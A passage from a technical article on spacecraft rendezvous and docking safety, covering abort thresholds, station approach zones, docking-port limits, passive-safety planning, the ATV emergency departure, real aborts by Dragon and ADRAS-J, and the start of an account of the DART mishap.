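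A policy network has flown on Astrobee as well. Stewart, Chapin and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory trained it in simulation by reinforcement learning and used it in place of the robot's standard position and attitude control (*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, 2025). According to GovCIO Media's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space*, the work concentrated on undocking, moving, turning and docking.

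Both experiments show that a network trained on the ground can work in weightlessness on real hardware, but the conditions were very different from an approach to a space station. Astrobee docks with a charging station inside the cabin, where the air slows it down, an astronaut can catch it, and it has no orbital drift to correct over a few metres. The Naval Research Laboratory's network replaced the controller, which carries out a movement, and did not have to plan an approach around a keep-out zone. CORTEX has been tested on the air table. The Ice2Thrust policy, the imitation-learned policy and Out-of-this-World-Model have run only in simulation, and none of the learned designs described here has yet docked one spacecraft with another.

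## How limits on distance and closing speed are set

The abort layer checks the chaser's distance and closing speed against limits that engineers set before launch, whatever guidance the chaser carries. An abort comes too late to prevent a collision if the limits are too loose, and the chaser abandons approaches that were going well if they are too tight. Some limits come from the space station's traffic rules and others from what a docking port can withstand. The speed limit at each distance depends mostly on how hard the chaser can brake.

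### The parts of an abort rule

An abort rule consists of a measured quantity, a threshold, a persistence count and a response. For example, engineers might program the chaser to abort if its closing speed exceeds 0.6 m/s in three successive checks at a range of 100 m. The threshold usually changes with range, so the same rule might permit 4 m/s at 1 km but only 0.2 m/s at 10 m. The persistence count keeps a single bad reading from ending the approach. The response can be milder than a full abort, such as stopping and waiting.

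A fixed threshold is one that people can change but the software cannot revise for itself in flight. Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues (2021), who served as NASA flight directors for Boeing's Starliner capsule, describe how its thresholds are updated in *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft*. Starliner keeps them in a parameter file, which controllers can update without rewriting the program. Some updates had to be ready within four hours. In that time, several people had to confirm that the right parameter had the right value, and the changed software might need to run in a simulator for several hours.

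A trigger can fail even when its threshold is right, as happened on Starliner's first flight, an uncrewed test in December 2019. The capsule was supposed to fire its engines at a set time on the mission clock to reach a stable orbit. A software error had started the clock about 11 hours before launch, so the clock was already past the time for the burn. Controllers rescued the flight with manual commands, but the capsule had used too much propellant to reach the space station. An abort rule can fail in the same way if it receives a wrong range, which is why it is given an independent range sensor.

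If Starliner had reached the station, both software and people would have applied the limits. According to Dempsey and colleagues, ground controllers would have monitored the approach, and the station's crew would have watched the capsule's telemetry and commanded an abort if it crossed predefined limits. Because people may have to apply such a limit within seconds, it must be simple enough to read off a display.

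### Zones around the space station

The outermost limit at the International Space Station is the approach ellipsoid, an imaginary boundary that governs all arriving and departing vehicles. NASA's *Crew Dragon Exits Station’s Approach Ellipsoid* (2020) gives its size as 4 km long, 2 km wide and 2 km deep. Its semi-axes are therefore 2,000 m along the direction of flight and 1,000 m in the other two directions. Bergez, Mongrard and colleagues, in *ATV Separation and Departure Strategy from Uncontrolled International Space Station*, turn it into a single number that software can check. With the axes used here, their formula is

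k² = (y/2000)² + (x/1000)² + (z/1000)²

with distances in metres. The chaser is inside the ellipsoid when k is less than 1. A chaser 1,500 m behind the station is inside, at k = 0.75, while one 1,500 m below it is outside, at k = 1.5. Bergez and colleagues, who were planning departures for Europe's uncrewed cargo ship, the Automated Transfer Vehicle, point out that the zone is far larger than the station. Nearly all of it is margin.

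*From Where did the Visiting Vehicle Requirements Come* (Lane, 2015) explains why NASA drew the boundary. Some of the requirements date from the 1980s, when NASA planned an uncrewed cargo carrier called the Orbital Maneuvering Vehicle, which never flew. Others came from demonstration programmes in the early 1990s. In the mid-1990s, the European and Japanese space agencies proposed building their own supply ships, and NASA wrote rules for these ships by combining the earlier requirements with its flight experience. NASA's *Interface Definition Document (IDD) for International Space Station (ISS) Visiting Vehicles (VVs)* (2000) applied to newly designed vehicles and exempted the Shuttle and the Russian Soyuz and Progress.

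NASA had to regulate spacecraft that other agencies would design and fly from their own control centres. The ellipsoid let those agencies choose their own approach and departure paths and gave everyone a clear boundary for measuring safety margins. Lane identifies collision as the main risk, and range and range rate (closing speed) as the main parameters.

The size of the ellipsoid was a compromise. A large zone gives more safety margin but takes up more space. With a small zone, minor changes in the analysis could create safety problems. Lane also lists the range of the radio link between the two spacecraft as a constraint. The chaser changes sensors during the approach, and close to the station its navigation is no longer accurate enough for coasting between calculated burns. Lane adds that command must be unified at some point, so the control centres need to begin joint operations early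 enough to prepare for critical events.

In addition to using the ellipsoid, the scheme has chasers aim for a point offset from the station during rendezvous, and their paths must stay safe for 24 hours. Corridors mark the space that engineers have analysed and found safe. They limit both risk and the amount of analysis, which Lane says should cover only what engineers need. A chaser outside its corridor may not be in immediate danger, but nobody has checked that it can get out safely from there.

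The keep-out sphere lies inside the ellipsoid, and sources give different sizes for it. The textbook chapter *Orbital Rendezvous* gives a radius of 200 m. The Planetary Society's *International Space Station approach zones*, which credits SpaceX, describes a sphere 200 m wide, which would make the radius 100 m. Lane's chart of ranges shows the sphere but does not give its size. The Planetary Society's figure is probably a radius mislabelled as a width, because other details in the NASA material fit a 200 m radius better. Lane's communications diagram shows visiting vehicles using relative GPS, which compares satellite-navigation readings from the two spacecraft, only outside about 200 m. The first of Dragon's close hold points is at 250 m, just outside a sphere with a 200 m radius.

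Hold points divide the rest of the approach into stages. Spaceflight Now's *Dragon rendezvous profile*, based on NASA diagrams, puts them at 250, 30 and 10 m below the station for the cargo version of Dragon, which a robotic arm catches at 10 m. At 250 m, astronauts send commands to check that they can make Dragon hold or abort. Starliner's software would likewise have stopped outside the keep-out sphere until controllers were satisfied and sent a command to proceed. Whereas an abort limit lets the chaser continue by default, a hold point requires someone to give permission, so a chaser that loses its radio link waits there.

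### What the docking port can withstand

At the end of the approach, the docking mechanism sets the limits. The agencies that run the space station have agreed on an International Docking System Standard so that spacecraft from different builders can dock with each other. NASA's *IDSS IDD Revision F* (2022) gives the conditions under which a port should be able to capture a visiting spacecraft.

| Quantity at first contact | Limiting value |
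|---|---|
| Closing speed | 0.05 to 0.10 m/s |
| Sideways speed | 0.04 m/s |
| Pitch and yaw rate, combined | 0.20° per second |
| Roll rate | 0.20° per second |
| Sideways misalignment | 0.10 m |
| Pitch and yaw misalignment, combined | 4.0° |
| Roll misalignment | 4.0° |

These are recommended design values. The binding requirements are the maximum forces on the mechanism, which engineers derived from these contact conditions. Builders may adjust the closing speed for the masses of the two vehicles. The port should cope with all the limiting values at once, with one exception for rotation, which also moves the port sideways. On the standard's 25-tonne reference vehicle, the docking port is 5.4 m from the centre of mass, so a pitch rate of 0.20° per second moves the port sideways at 1.9 cm/s, almost half of the 4 cm/s allowance.

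An abort rule has to act well before these limits apply. A chaser drifting sideways at 4 cm/s reaches the 10 cm misalignment limit in 2.5 seconds. Even at the highest permitted closing speed, it moves only 25 cm closer in that time, and by then it is too late to break off. Engineers therefore work backwards from the port, setting a corridor that narrows and a speed limit that falls as the chaser gets closer.

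### A speed limit derived from braking

Dunlap and colleagues use a speed limit of this kind as the test case for their comparison of four run-time filters:

v ≤ ν0 + ν1·r

Here v is the chaser's speed relative to the target, r is the distance between them, ν0 is the highest speed permitted at contact, and ν1 sets how quickly the permitted speed rises with distance. The limit applies to speed in every direction, so it is stricter than a limit on closing speed alone.

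A limit like this is useful only if the chaser can obey it. Suppose the chaser is exactly at the limit and flying straight at the target. Every second the distance shrinks by v metres, so the permitted speed falls by ν1·v, and the chaser must slow down at least that fast. Its thrusters may also have to overcome the orbital terms in the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, which can reach 3n²r for the height term and 2nv for the Coriolis term. Adding these together gives the braking that the thrusters must be able to supply:

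a = 3n²r + (2n + ν1)v

If the thrusters can supply the deceleration that the speed limit requires at every distance, a chaser that starts within the limit can always stay within it, so the states that satisfy the limit form a safe set. Otherwise, some states that satisfy the limit lead unavoidably to a violation, and a rule that triggers only when the limit is violated will act too late to prevent it.

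The sum is pessimistic because it assumes every term works against the chaser at once. Coriolis acceleration acts at right angles to the motion, so it changes the chaser's direction but not its speed. If the chaser approaches from directly above or below, the height term helps it slow down. The extra allowance makes little difference near the target because both orbital terms are small there.

In the published example, ν0 is 0.2 m/s and ν1 is 4n, or about 0.0041 per second. These values give a speed limit of 4.3 m/s at 1 km, 0.61 m/s at 100 m and 0.24 m/s at 10 m. A chaser flying exactly at the limit would take about 12.5 minutes to cover the last kilometre. At contact the limit equals ν0, which is twice the highest contact speed in the docking standard's range, so a spacecraft using a standard port would need a lower ν0.

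ν1 must also be large enough to allow safe parking orbits. A chaser coasting around the target on a closed ellipse passes closest to it directly above or below, at a distance b and a speed of at least 2nb. With ν0 set to zero, a ν1 below 2n would make this harmless coasting a violation. A ν1 of 4n allows it, along with some motion across the orbit.

Dunlap and colleagues make a units error when they check that the spacecraft can brake hard enough. At 10 km, the largest distance they consider, the formula permits 41 m/s and requires braking at 0.29 m/s². They compare the 0.29 with a maximum thrust of 1, which is a force in newtons, so the check appears to pass easily. On a 12 kg spacecraft, 1 N produces only 0.083 m/s², less than a third of the required braking.

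A separate cap of 10 m/s on each axis rescues the example. For motion along one axis, the cap takes over from the sloping limit at about 2.4 km. The required braking there is

3n² × 2,386 + 6n × 10 = 0.0075 + 0.0616 ≈ 0.069 m/s²

and the available 0.083 m/s² is enough, with about 17% to spare. Farther out, the permitted speed no longer falls as the chaser approaches, so the thrusters only have to overcome the orbital terms, which total at most 0.052 m/s² at 10 km. A chaser flying diagonally can reach 17 m/s without breaking the cap on any axis. It then needs 0.120 m/s², but it can brake with all three axes at once, which gives it 0.144 m/s². The published limits therefore work, although the published check does not establish it.

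### Margins for delay and error

The calculation so far assumes perfect measurements and thrusters that respond immediately. A real chaser keeps moving while the software collects enough readings to satisfy the persistence count, computes a response and waits for the thrusters to build up force. Engineers can estimate the distance it needs as

d = v·t + v²/2a + e

where t is the total delay, a is the braking acceleration and e is the largest error they expect in the measured range. The abort limit has to lie at least this far outside whatever it protects.

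The table applies this to the 12 kg spacecraft at its speed limit. It assumes a five-second delay, made up of three seconds for checking, one for computing and one for the thrusters. It leaves out the range error and the orbital terms.

| Distance from target | Speed limit | Distance covered in 5 s | Braking distance | Time to contact without braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,386 m | 10 m/s | 50 m | 600 m | 239 s |
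| 1,000 m | 4.31 m/s | 22 m | 111 m | 232 s |
| 100 m | 0.61 m/s | 3.1 m | 2.2 m | 164 s |
| 10 m | 0.24 m/s | 1.2 m | 0.35 m | 41 s |

Far from the target, braking takes up most of the required distance, so stronger thrusters would help most. At 100 m and closer, the spacecraft travels farther during the delay than while braking, so faster software would help more. Range error matters most near the port. An error of 5 m is trivial at 1 km, but at 10 m it raises the required distance from about 1.6 m to 6.6 m, leaving little room for a normal approach. Engineers therefore cannot use a range sensor's long-distance error figure all the way to docking.

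A speed limit that suits one spacecraft may be dangerous for another. The 500 kg servicing spacecraft in the CORTEX simulations can brake at only 2.4 mm/s². At 250 m from the target, the published formula would allow it to fly at 1.2 m/s, but it would need about 314 m to stop from that speed. It would therefore hit the target even though it had obeyed the limit until it was too late to brake.

### False aborts and missed aborts

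Closing-speed readings are noisy, so even a chaser flying exactly to plan will sometimes appear to exceed a limit. If each check has a probability p of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N checks is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm and the rule is checked once a second for 30 minutes, N is 1,800 and P is about 1.8%, or one approach in 56. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* limits the mean probability of losing the mission to 1 in 55. The two figures measure different things, because a chaser can usually try again after a false abort. But if every false abort ended the mission, this one rule would account for almost all of the allowed probability. Ten rules with the same independent false-alarm rate would abort 16% of good approaches.

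Engineers can reduce false aborts by raising the threshold or by requiring several bad readings in a row. The second method works well against random noise. Suppose the system takes one reading per second, and one in a thousand is falsely over the limit. A rule that aborts on a single bad reading would then break off about 83% of half-hour approaches. Requiring two successive bad readings cuts this to about 0.18%, but delays the abort by one second, during which a chaser at 0.61 m/s travels 61 cm.

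The benefit of a persistence count depends on errors being independent from one check to the next. Navigation software smooths its estimates over time, so a bad reading tends to affect several estimates in a row. A constant error, such as one from a miscalibrated range sensor, affects every estimate, and no persistence count will remove it. Some disturbances also last longer than a few checks. Under NASA's crew requirements, approaches should tolerate brief periods of degraded navigation caused by lighting, and lighting should not force a chaser to abort. An abort rule has to tolerate such a period but still respond to a real fault that looks the same for the first few seconds.

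Near the port, dangerous closing speeds are only slightly higher than normal ones. For example, the planned speed might be 7.5 cm/s, the middle of the docking standard's range, and the threshold 10 cm/s, the standard's upper limit. If the speed errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold must be about 4.3 standard deviations above the planned speed to keep the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 100,000 per reading. The sensor's standard deviation can then be no more than about 0.6 cm/s. If an alarm requires three independent readings in a row above the threshold, a gap of about two standard deviations gives the same false-alarm chance, so the sensor can have twice the noise.

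The same settings also affect missed aborts. If a chaser's true speed is exactly at the threshold, only half of its speed readings will be above it. A rule that reacts to a single reading then triggers after two checks on average, while one that needs three in a row takes 14, or 12 seconds longer at one check a second. If the true speed is above the threshold by two standard deviations of the measurement error, the three-reading rule triggers after little more than three checks. Requiring consecutive readings therefore delays the response mostly in marginal cases. Engineers can compensate by setting the threshold below the speed that would do damage, but a lower threshold brings back some of the false alarms that the requirement removed.

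Engineers cannot eliminate missed aborts or false aborts for a given sensor. Since a missed abort is far worse than a false one, they can accept many more false aborts than missed ones. They must still limit false aborts, because every abort is itself a manoeuvre close to another spacecraft, and a crew that sees frequent false alarms may become slower to act on a real one.

### Hazards that distance and speed don't reveal

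The caution in fixed limits, which some complain is excessive, adds little time to an approach as long as the limits don't also cause many false aborts. Based on stopping distance alone, the 12 kg spacecraft could fly at 4.1 m/s when 100 m from the target, nearly seven times the published limit. Obeying the limit over those 100 m takes about four and a half minutes, so flying faster would save less than four minutes of a journey that takes many hours.

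Fixed zones can also be the wrong shape, as War on the Rocks argues about keep-out spheres meant to protect satellites from threatening neighbours. A satellite above or below another naturally drifts away from it, so a large zone in those directions is unnecessary. In other directions, waiting for an intruder to enter the sphere may leave too little time to move away, and a sphere big enough to give adequate warning would make much of the orbit unusable. This argument applies less to docking, where the approach is expected and the speed limit applies long before the chaser reaches the sphere. Zones also don't have to be spheres. The approach ellipsoid is longer along the orbit, and JAXA's *JERG-2-026*, a Japanese standard for servicing satellites, permits a keep-out zone of any shape that encloses the target and allows for errors in its estimated orbit and attitude.

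More seriously, a chaser can satisfy every limit on distance and speed and still be in danger. The chaser that brakes 200 m behind the target and overshoots by 1.1 cm/s is drifting towards a collision. The published formula would permit 1.02 m/s at that distance, about 90 times its actual speed, because the limit is based on braking and protects only a chaser that can still brake. The space station's requirement that the path stay safe for 24 hours covers this hazard, and software has to predict the chaser's motion to check it.

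The station's rotation is another hazard that range readings can fail to show. During docking, the space station switches off its attitude control from first contact until controllers confirm a good capture. If the capture is incomplete, the station may drift for much longer. Bergez and colleagues simulated 1,000 such cases and found that the station turned at up to 0.22° per second and could reach most attitudes within 20 minutes. At the maximum rate, a point on the structure 50 m from the centre moves at 19 cm/s, almost twice the highest recommended contact speed. A chaser 100 m out would have to fly sideways at 38 cm/s to stay lined up with the port. If it stayed still, it would leave its corridor without any change in its distance or closing speed.

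Thruster exhaust can damage the target's solar panels or push the target even when the chaser stays well clear. Braking makes this worse, since a chaser slows down by firing towards the target. A higher speed limit therefore also allows a stronger plume during braking.

Engineers deal with these hazards by adding separate rules. NASA's crew requirements call for a flight around the station at less than 250 m, with a minimum distance that depends partly on separate plume and trajectory rules. For the Shuttle, NASA's *Rendezvous Guidance and Procedures Officer Console Handbook* (2005) had separate chapters on plumes, on catching a rotating payload and on breaking off a rendezvous. Separate rules answer the objection in principle, but each one causes its own false alarms and may need a measurement that is hard to get. A chaser can measure its distance from almost any target, but it needs a clear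 view of recognisable features to measure how the target is turning. A dead satellite is more likely than a space station to be tumbling, and less likely to carry markers that make tumbling easy to measure.

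## What a spacecraft does when it aborts

An abort limit determines only when the chaser breaks off its approach. The right next step depends on where the chaser is and what has failed. It can hold its position, retreat the way it came, fire a single escape burn, or shut off its thrusters and drift.

| Response | What must still work | Where it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Relative navigation and fine thruster control | On the target's own orbit, or elsewhere for as long as the thrusters can counter the drift |
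| Retreat | The same, plus a clear path back | Inside the approach corridor, if the fault hasn't affected control |
| Escape burn | Enough thrusters and a rough knowledge of attitude | Where the burn's direction and size suit the chaser's position |
| Free drift | Nothing | Only on a path that already misses the target |

A hold gives controllers time to think, but it is a poor response to a navigation fault because the chaser would be holding a position it has measured wrongly. An escape burn needs far less information than a hold, so it suits the worst faults.

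*Verification and Validation of Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Safety* (Comellini, Vasconcelos and McHugh, 2024), a study for the European Space Agency (ESA), distinguishes a *cancel* from an *abort*. The chaser cancels when the approach may no longer succeed but nothing is in danger, and aborts when safety is in doubt. *Close-Proximity Operations Design, Analysis, and Validation for Non-Cooperative Targets* (2025) applies the distinction to ClearSpace-1, a mission to capture a discarded rocket part with a robotic arm. On that mission, a cancel returns the chaser to a holding point for another try, while an abort is a harsher manoeuvre that puts it on a path that misses the target without further thrust.

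The size of an escape burn matters as much as its direction. Suppose a chaser is 20 m behind the target on the same orbit and backs straight away at 0.5 m/s. By the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, it drops to a lower, faster orbit and passes about 700 m below the target 21 minutes later. If it backs away at only 1 cm/s, it passes just 26 m below the target after about half an hour, which would be inside the structure of a large space station. A slow retreat is therefore safe only if the thrusters keep working afterwards.

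### Passive safety and the 24-hour rule

A path has passive safety if the chaser would miss the target for a stated time after losing all thrust. *Successive Convexification for Passively-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit* (2025), which plans approaches to a station near the Moon, turns this into a condition on every point of the path. Write s(t) for the chaser's position and velocity at time t, and Φ(τ) for the matrix that carries them forward through τ seconds of drift. The condition is then

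position of Φ(τ)s(t) is outside A, for every τ from 0 to T

where A is the region the chaser must avoid and T is how long the path must stay safe. The condition has to hold at every t because the thrusters could fail at any moment.

At the International Space Station, T is 24 hours, or nearly 16 orbits. An unnoticed error of 1 cm/s in forward speed moves the chaser about 2.6 km along the orbit in a day, so a path that clears the station comfortably on its first pass may hit it on a later one. Engineers therefore have to test the path with the largest errors they expect as well as with its planned values. Bergez and colleagues applied the 24-hour rule in this way to Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), which would spend that time waiting while its control centre planned the end of the mission.

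The rule gives no protection after the 24 hours, so somebody must regain control or plan another manoeuvre by then. It also cannot cover the last part of a docking, because a chaser on course for the port will hit the target if its thrusters stop.

### Choosing only paths with a way out

A guidance algorithm can include passive safety as a constraint in its optimisation problem. For each drift time τ, the backward reachable set contains every state from which the chaser would drift into the forbidden region after exactly τ seconds. A passively safe path stays outside all of these sets.

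Staying outside a set is not a convex condition, but it is manageable if the forbidden region has flat faces. Under linear equations of motion, every backward reachable set then has flat faces too, and a state is outside the set if it lies beyond any one of them. The planner can pick a face and re-solve, as CORTEX does with the flat walls around its keep-out zone. Near the Moon, where the motion is strongly nonlinear, *Successive Convexification* linearizes the equations again in each round.

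Close to the target, the chaser instead needs active safety, meaning that it can still avoid a collision with the thrust it has left. *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025) requires passive safety beyond a chosen distance and active safety within it. It assumes that engineers have already worked out a separate safe region for each level of thruster failure, and the path must stay inside the region for the level the mission has to survive. The planner can also favour states from which the chaser could survive a worse failure.

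If the abort layer stores a single escape burn, the passive test needs only a small change. The planner adds the burn's velocity change to s(t) and checks that the resulting drift misses the target. This treats the burn as instantaneous, so a long burn needs its own simulation.

A more general test allows the chaser to keep steering after the fault. *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (2024) requires that, after a failure at any point, the chaser can stay outside the keep-out zone for a set number of steps with limited thrust, imperfect measurements and disturbances. In outline, the calculation runs backwards from the last step. If K_j is the set of acceptable states at step j, then

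K_j = the states outside the keep-out zone from which some available command leads into K_(j+1), whatever the disturbance

The planner uses only states in K_0. Software usually has to approximate such sets. The approximation must err on the small side, even though this rules out some good paths, because a set that is too large includes states from which the chaser cannot escape.

*Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) requires the chaser to be able to manoeuvre from every point on its path to a higher or lower circular orbit, even with some thrusters stuck off. It must be able to remain safely in that orbit indefinitely, not just for a fixed period. The paper favours active over passive safety because it leaves more paths to choose from, which can reduce the propellant needed for a normal approach. However, the chaser then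 depends on its remaining thrusters to abort safely.

An active abort also depends on the software that computes the manoeuvre. A proof that an escape exists is little use if the software can't find it in time. The method in *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) can produce an active abort anywhere on an approach near the Moon. It does this by rerunning its arrival planner with one velocity condition removed, so a solver fault could block the escape as well as the approach, as in CORTEX.

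### Parking on a closed ellipse

After escaping, the chaser needs somewhere to wait. A closed ellipse around the target keeps it nearby without using fuel. In the target-centred frame, the simplest one is

x = b sin nt

y = 2b cos nt

so the chaser moves twice as far along the orbit as it does up and down. CORTEX retreats to an ellipse of this kind. If R is the radius of the outer approach zone, Wijayatunga and colleagues start the ellipse at y = R/2, with a vertical speed of nR/4 and no forward speed. For a chaser level with the target at that moment, b is R/4. The keep-out zone therefore has to be less than a quarter as wide as the approach zone, or the ellipse will cut through it.

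This ellipse is safe only while it stays centred on the target. If the forward speed is off by 1 cm/s, the ellipse drifts along the orbit by about 184 m per revolution, and its edge eventually crosses the target.

Sideways motion solves this problem. Suppose the chaser also swings across the orbital plane as z = c cos nt. It is then farthest to the side whenever it is level with the target, and its distance from the target's line of flight is

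√(b² sin² nt + c² cos² nt)

which never falls below the smaller of b and c. With both at 100 m, the chaser circles the line of flight at 100 m however far it drifts along it. The same 1 cm/s error raises or lowers the path by at most 39 m, leaving at least 61 m of clearance, although air drag will reduce this over time. Engineers call the drifting version a walking safety ellipse. In the ClearSpace-1 design, the chaser uses it to approach as well as to wait, spiralling towards the target on a path that misses it by design.

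### The Automated Transfer Vehicle's emergency departure

Bergez and colleagues studied a harder case than an ordinary escape. They assumed that the station's docking port had caught the probe on the ATV's nose but could not pull it in and lock it. With its attitude control still off, the station would turn slowly with the ATV attached, and the ATV could be pointing in any direction by the time anyone decided that it should leave.

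Controllers might need more than 20 minutes to be sure that the docking had failed. The ATV then had to be gone within 110 minutes of first contact, so that the station could be returned to normal during its next pass over Russian ground stations. In the simulations, its antenna could reach a relay satellite for an average of 48% of those 110 minutes, and in the worst cases not at all. The team could not rely on controllers on the ground to compute a departure, and the station's crew had no means of doing so, so the team stored a plan on board that the crew could start at any time and at any attitude.

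The crew starts the ATV's escape with two different commands, to prevent an accidental departure. The ATV accepts the first command only if it is in docking mode. It then checks its systems, reports that it is ready and waits for a final go-ahead. Explosive charges cut the vehicle free and leave the probe in the port. Pulling the probe out with thrusters would be riskier, since the ATV might fire its escape burn while still attached, which Bergez and colleagues class as catastrophic.

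The rest is automatic:

1. **Boost of 2 m/s.** The ATV fires away from the direction its nose is pointing, and so away from the port, wherever the station has turned. With 150 N of thrust this takes 160 to 270 seconds, depending on the vehicle's mass.
2. **Drift for 21 minutes.** The ATV turns to put sunlight on its solar panels, which takes up to 11 minutes. The turn also restores contact with the ground and gives its star trackers a clear view. They need about 3 minutes to correct the attitude estimate, which leaves about 7 minutes to spare.
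3. **Another boost of 2 m/s.** The ATV fires straight forwards or straight backwards along the orbit, in whichever direction the opening boost already carried it.

The last boost makes the departure permanent by changing the ATV's speed along the orbit, the only direction in which a change in speed alters how long the ATV takes to go round the Earth. By the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, a 2 m/s change in that direction makes the ATV drift about 33 km farther from the station on every orbit. The last boost must not oppose the opening one, or their drifts would partly cancel. The software can pick the wrong direction if its attitude estimate is off, but only when the opening boost was almost at right angles to the orbit's direction and so caused hardly any drift to cancel.

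The worst case is a first boost that is almost purely sideways. At the station's altitude, a 2 m/s boost carries the ATV about 1,750 m out of the orbital plane in a quarter of an orbit, and another quarter-orbit brings it back. Without the second boost, the ATV could hit the station 45 to 50 minutes after leaving it. The 21-minute drift is timed to prevent this, with the second boost beginning just after the ATV reaches its greatest distance. The ATV moves a little closer while the engines fire, then moves away permanently.

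Bergez and colleagues simulated 1,000 ATV departures, choosing the starting direction at random and adding errors in the attitude estimate, the station's rotation, and the size and direction of both boosts. To pass, the ATV had to move steadily away from the station until it reached 1,000 m, then stay at least that far away for 24 hours. It also had to leave the approach ellipsoid and stay out. All 1,000 departures passed. The closest the ATV came on any return was 1,330 m, and after a day it was between 200 and 1,500 km away. Shortening the drift before the second boost by 3 minutes would have added about 200 m to the closest distance, but the team preferred to give controllers more time to check the vehicle.

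If the runs are independent and the error ranges are right, 1,000 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 departures in 1,000 would break the limit. The simulations assume that the ATV's systems work normally, so the result does not cover a failure to perform the second boost. If propulsion failed during the drift after a sideways departure, the vehicle would be heading back to the station.

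### When an abort becomes the greater danger

In the last few metres, manoeuvres that normally protect the target can damage it, because braking sends exhaust straight at it. CORTEX has a rule against sending exhaust within a set angle of the target, but its abort begins by cancelling the chaser's velocity, so the two requirements conflict close to the port.

A spacecraft may also be too close to the port to stop when it aborts. The 500 kg spacecraft in the CORTEX simulations can brake at 2.4 mm/s². If it approaches a standard docking port at 10 cm/s and its thrusters take five seconds to respond, it needs about 2.6 m to stop. If it starts an abort 2.2 m out, it still reaches the port, but at about 4 cm/s, which is below the 5 cm/s specified in the docking standard for the latches to work. It would spray the port with exhaust and probably bounce off. Firing sideways would be worse, because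 the spacecraft would arrive about 35 cm off centre, and the port can tolerate only 10 cm. A well-aligned spacecraft at that distance would do better to continue and dock.

Comellini and colleagues use the term "point of no return" for the moment when continuing with the capture becomes safer than an avoidance manoeuvre. Until then, the chaser must be able to abort, and inside the keep-out zone it must be able to do so without an outside command. The distance at which this point occurs depends on closing speed, braking power, delay, the capture mechanism and the target's motion. For example, a tumbling target can swing a solar panel into an escape route that was clear when the approach began a minute earlier.

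The ClearSpace-1 design uses two corridors, one inside the other. If the chaser strays from the inner approach corridor but stays within the wider abort corridor, it cancels the approach and returns to its holding point. If it leaves the abort corridor, it aborts. The designers judged that cancelling near the point of no return would be too slow to be safe, so any departure from the approach corridor there triggers an abort. They sized both corridors to leave room for these manoeuvres.

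Before the chaser crosses the point of no return, its software makes one more check. Ground controllers decide whether the chaser may enter the keep-out zone, but the chaser itself decides whether to begin the capture. To begin, it must have working sensors and thrusters, have a reliable estimate of its position and attitude, and be inside the approach corridor. This check matters more than the earlier ones because the chaser cannot abort afterwards.

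### Aborts in flight

ESA tested an escape burn on the first ATV before letting it near the station. *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (ESA, 2008) describes how the vehicle's independent safety computer shut out the normal control systems and fired the thrusters for 200 seconds. The test took place well away from the station, so it showed that the switchover and burn worked but did not test the detection of a real fault.

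Dragon and ADRAS-J have since aborted during real approaches. Their operators describe three aborts, none of which began with the chaser too close or moving too fast.

SpaceX's tenth Dragon cargo flight aborted its approach to the space station on 22 February 2017, when it was seven-tenths of a mile (1.1 km) away, according to Fortune (2017). NASA's *SpaceX Dragon Rendezvous and Docking Waved Off for Today* (2017) reports that the onboard computers found an incorrect value in the data on Dragon's location relative to the station. A NASA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that the capsule moved onto a path around the station that set up another attempt 24 hours later.

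The fault started on the ground, although the spokesman described it as an error in Dragon's GPS. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2017) attributed the abort to an incorrect state vector (the station's position and velocity) in data sent up to Dragon. The NASA Office of Inspector General later traced it to an operator error that came from using an uncertified software tool. Dragon reached the station a day late. Its actual path may have been safe, which would make this a false abort in the strict sense, but a capsule with the wrong position for the station has no sound basis for continuing its approach.

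The Japanese satellite ADRAS-J was sent to inspect a spent rocket stage, 11 m long, that had no docking aids or radio link. In June 2024 it had completed a third of a circle around the stage, at a distance of about 50 m, when an unexpected attitude anomaly triggered an abort. According to the satellite's operator, Astroscale (2024), the software commands an abort manoeuvre only if it detects a fault within a certain distance of the target, and it selects one of several manoeuvres based on the satellite's position and direction. ADRAS-J moved away safely and returned to complete two full circuits on 15 and 16 July (Astroscale, 2024). JAXA's *CRD2 Phase I / ADRAS-J Update* (2024) confirmed that the July observations had produced images of the stage.

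On 30 November the satellite went closer, flying straight in from 50 m behind the stage to a position about 15 m below the planned capture point. It held there until another attitude anomaly, this time relative to the stage, triggered an abort. Astroscale (2024) says that the satellite again moved away safely, but it had not reached the point from which a future mission would begin its capture, and the company was still investigating the cause on 11 December. Astroscale presents both events as proof that its collision avoidance works. They show that the satellite could detect a fault and leave without help from the ground, but the company's statements give no figures for the escape paths, so outsiders cannot tell how much margin it had.

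## Why the abort layer needs its own sensors, computer and software

Dragon and ADRAS-J aborted because their software detected a fault. A fault is much harder to detect when it is in the position estimate and the abort layer uses the same estimate as the guidance. The chaser may then seem to be within its limits during a dangerous approach, or the software may compute an escape from the wrong position. NASA lost a mission this way in 2005.

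### How DART hit its target

NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) on 15 April 2005 for a 24-hour mission. It was supposed to find the MUBLCOM satellite and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. DART had no learned guidance. Its software mostly ran a timed sequence of fixed commands, an approach its builder had carried over from a launch vehicle. DART also could not receive commands, because the project wanted to demonstrate full autonomy.

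NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the collision to a velocity error. DART's software kept a running estimate of position and speed, which it updated with measurements roughly as follows:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain K sets how far each measurement moves the estimate. If the estimate and the measurements disagreed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started a new one from the main GPS receiver. But that receiver's velocity measurement was wrong by about 0.6 m/s, which, if uncorrected, produces a position error of about 108 m in three minutes. The estimate therefore kept diverging, and the software restarted it about once every three minutes for the rest of the mission.

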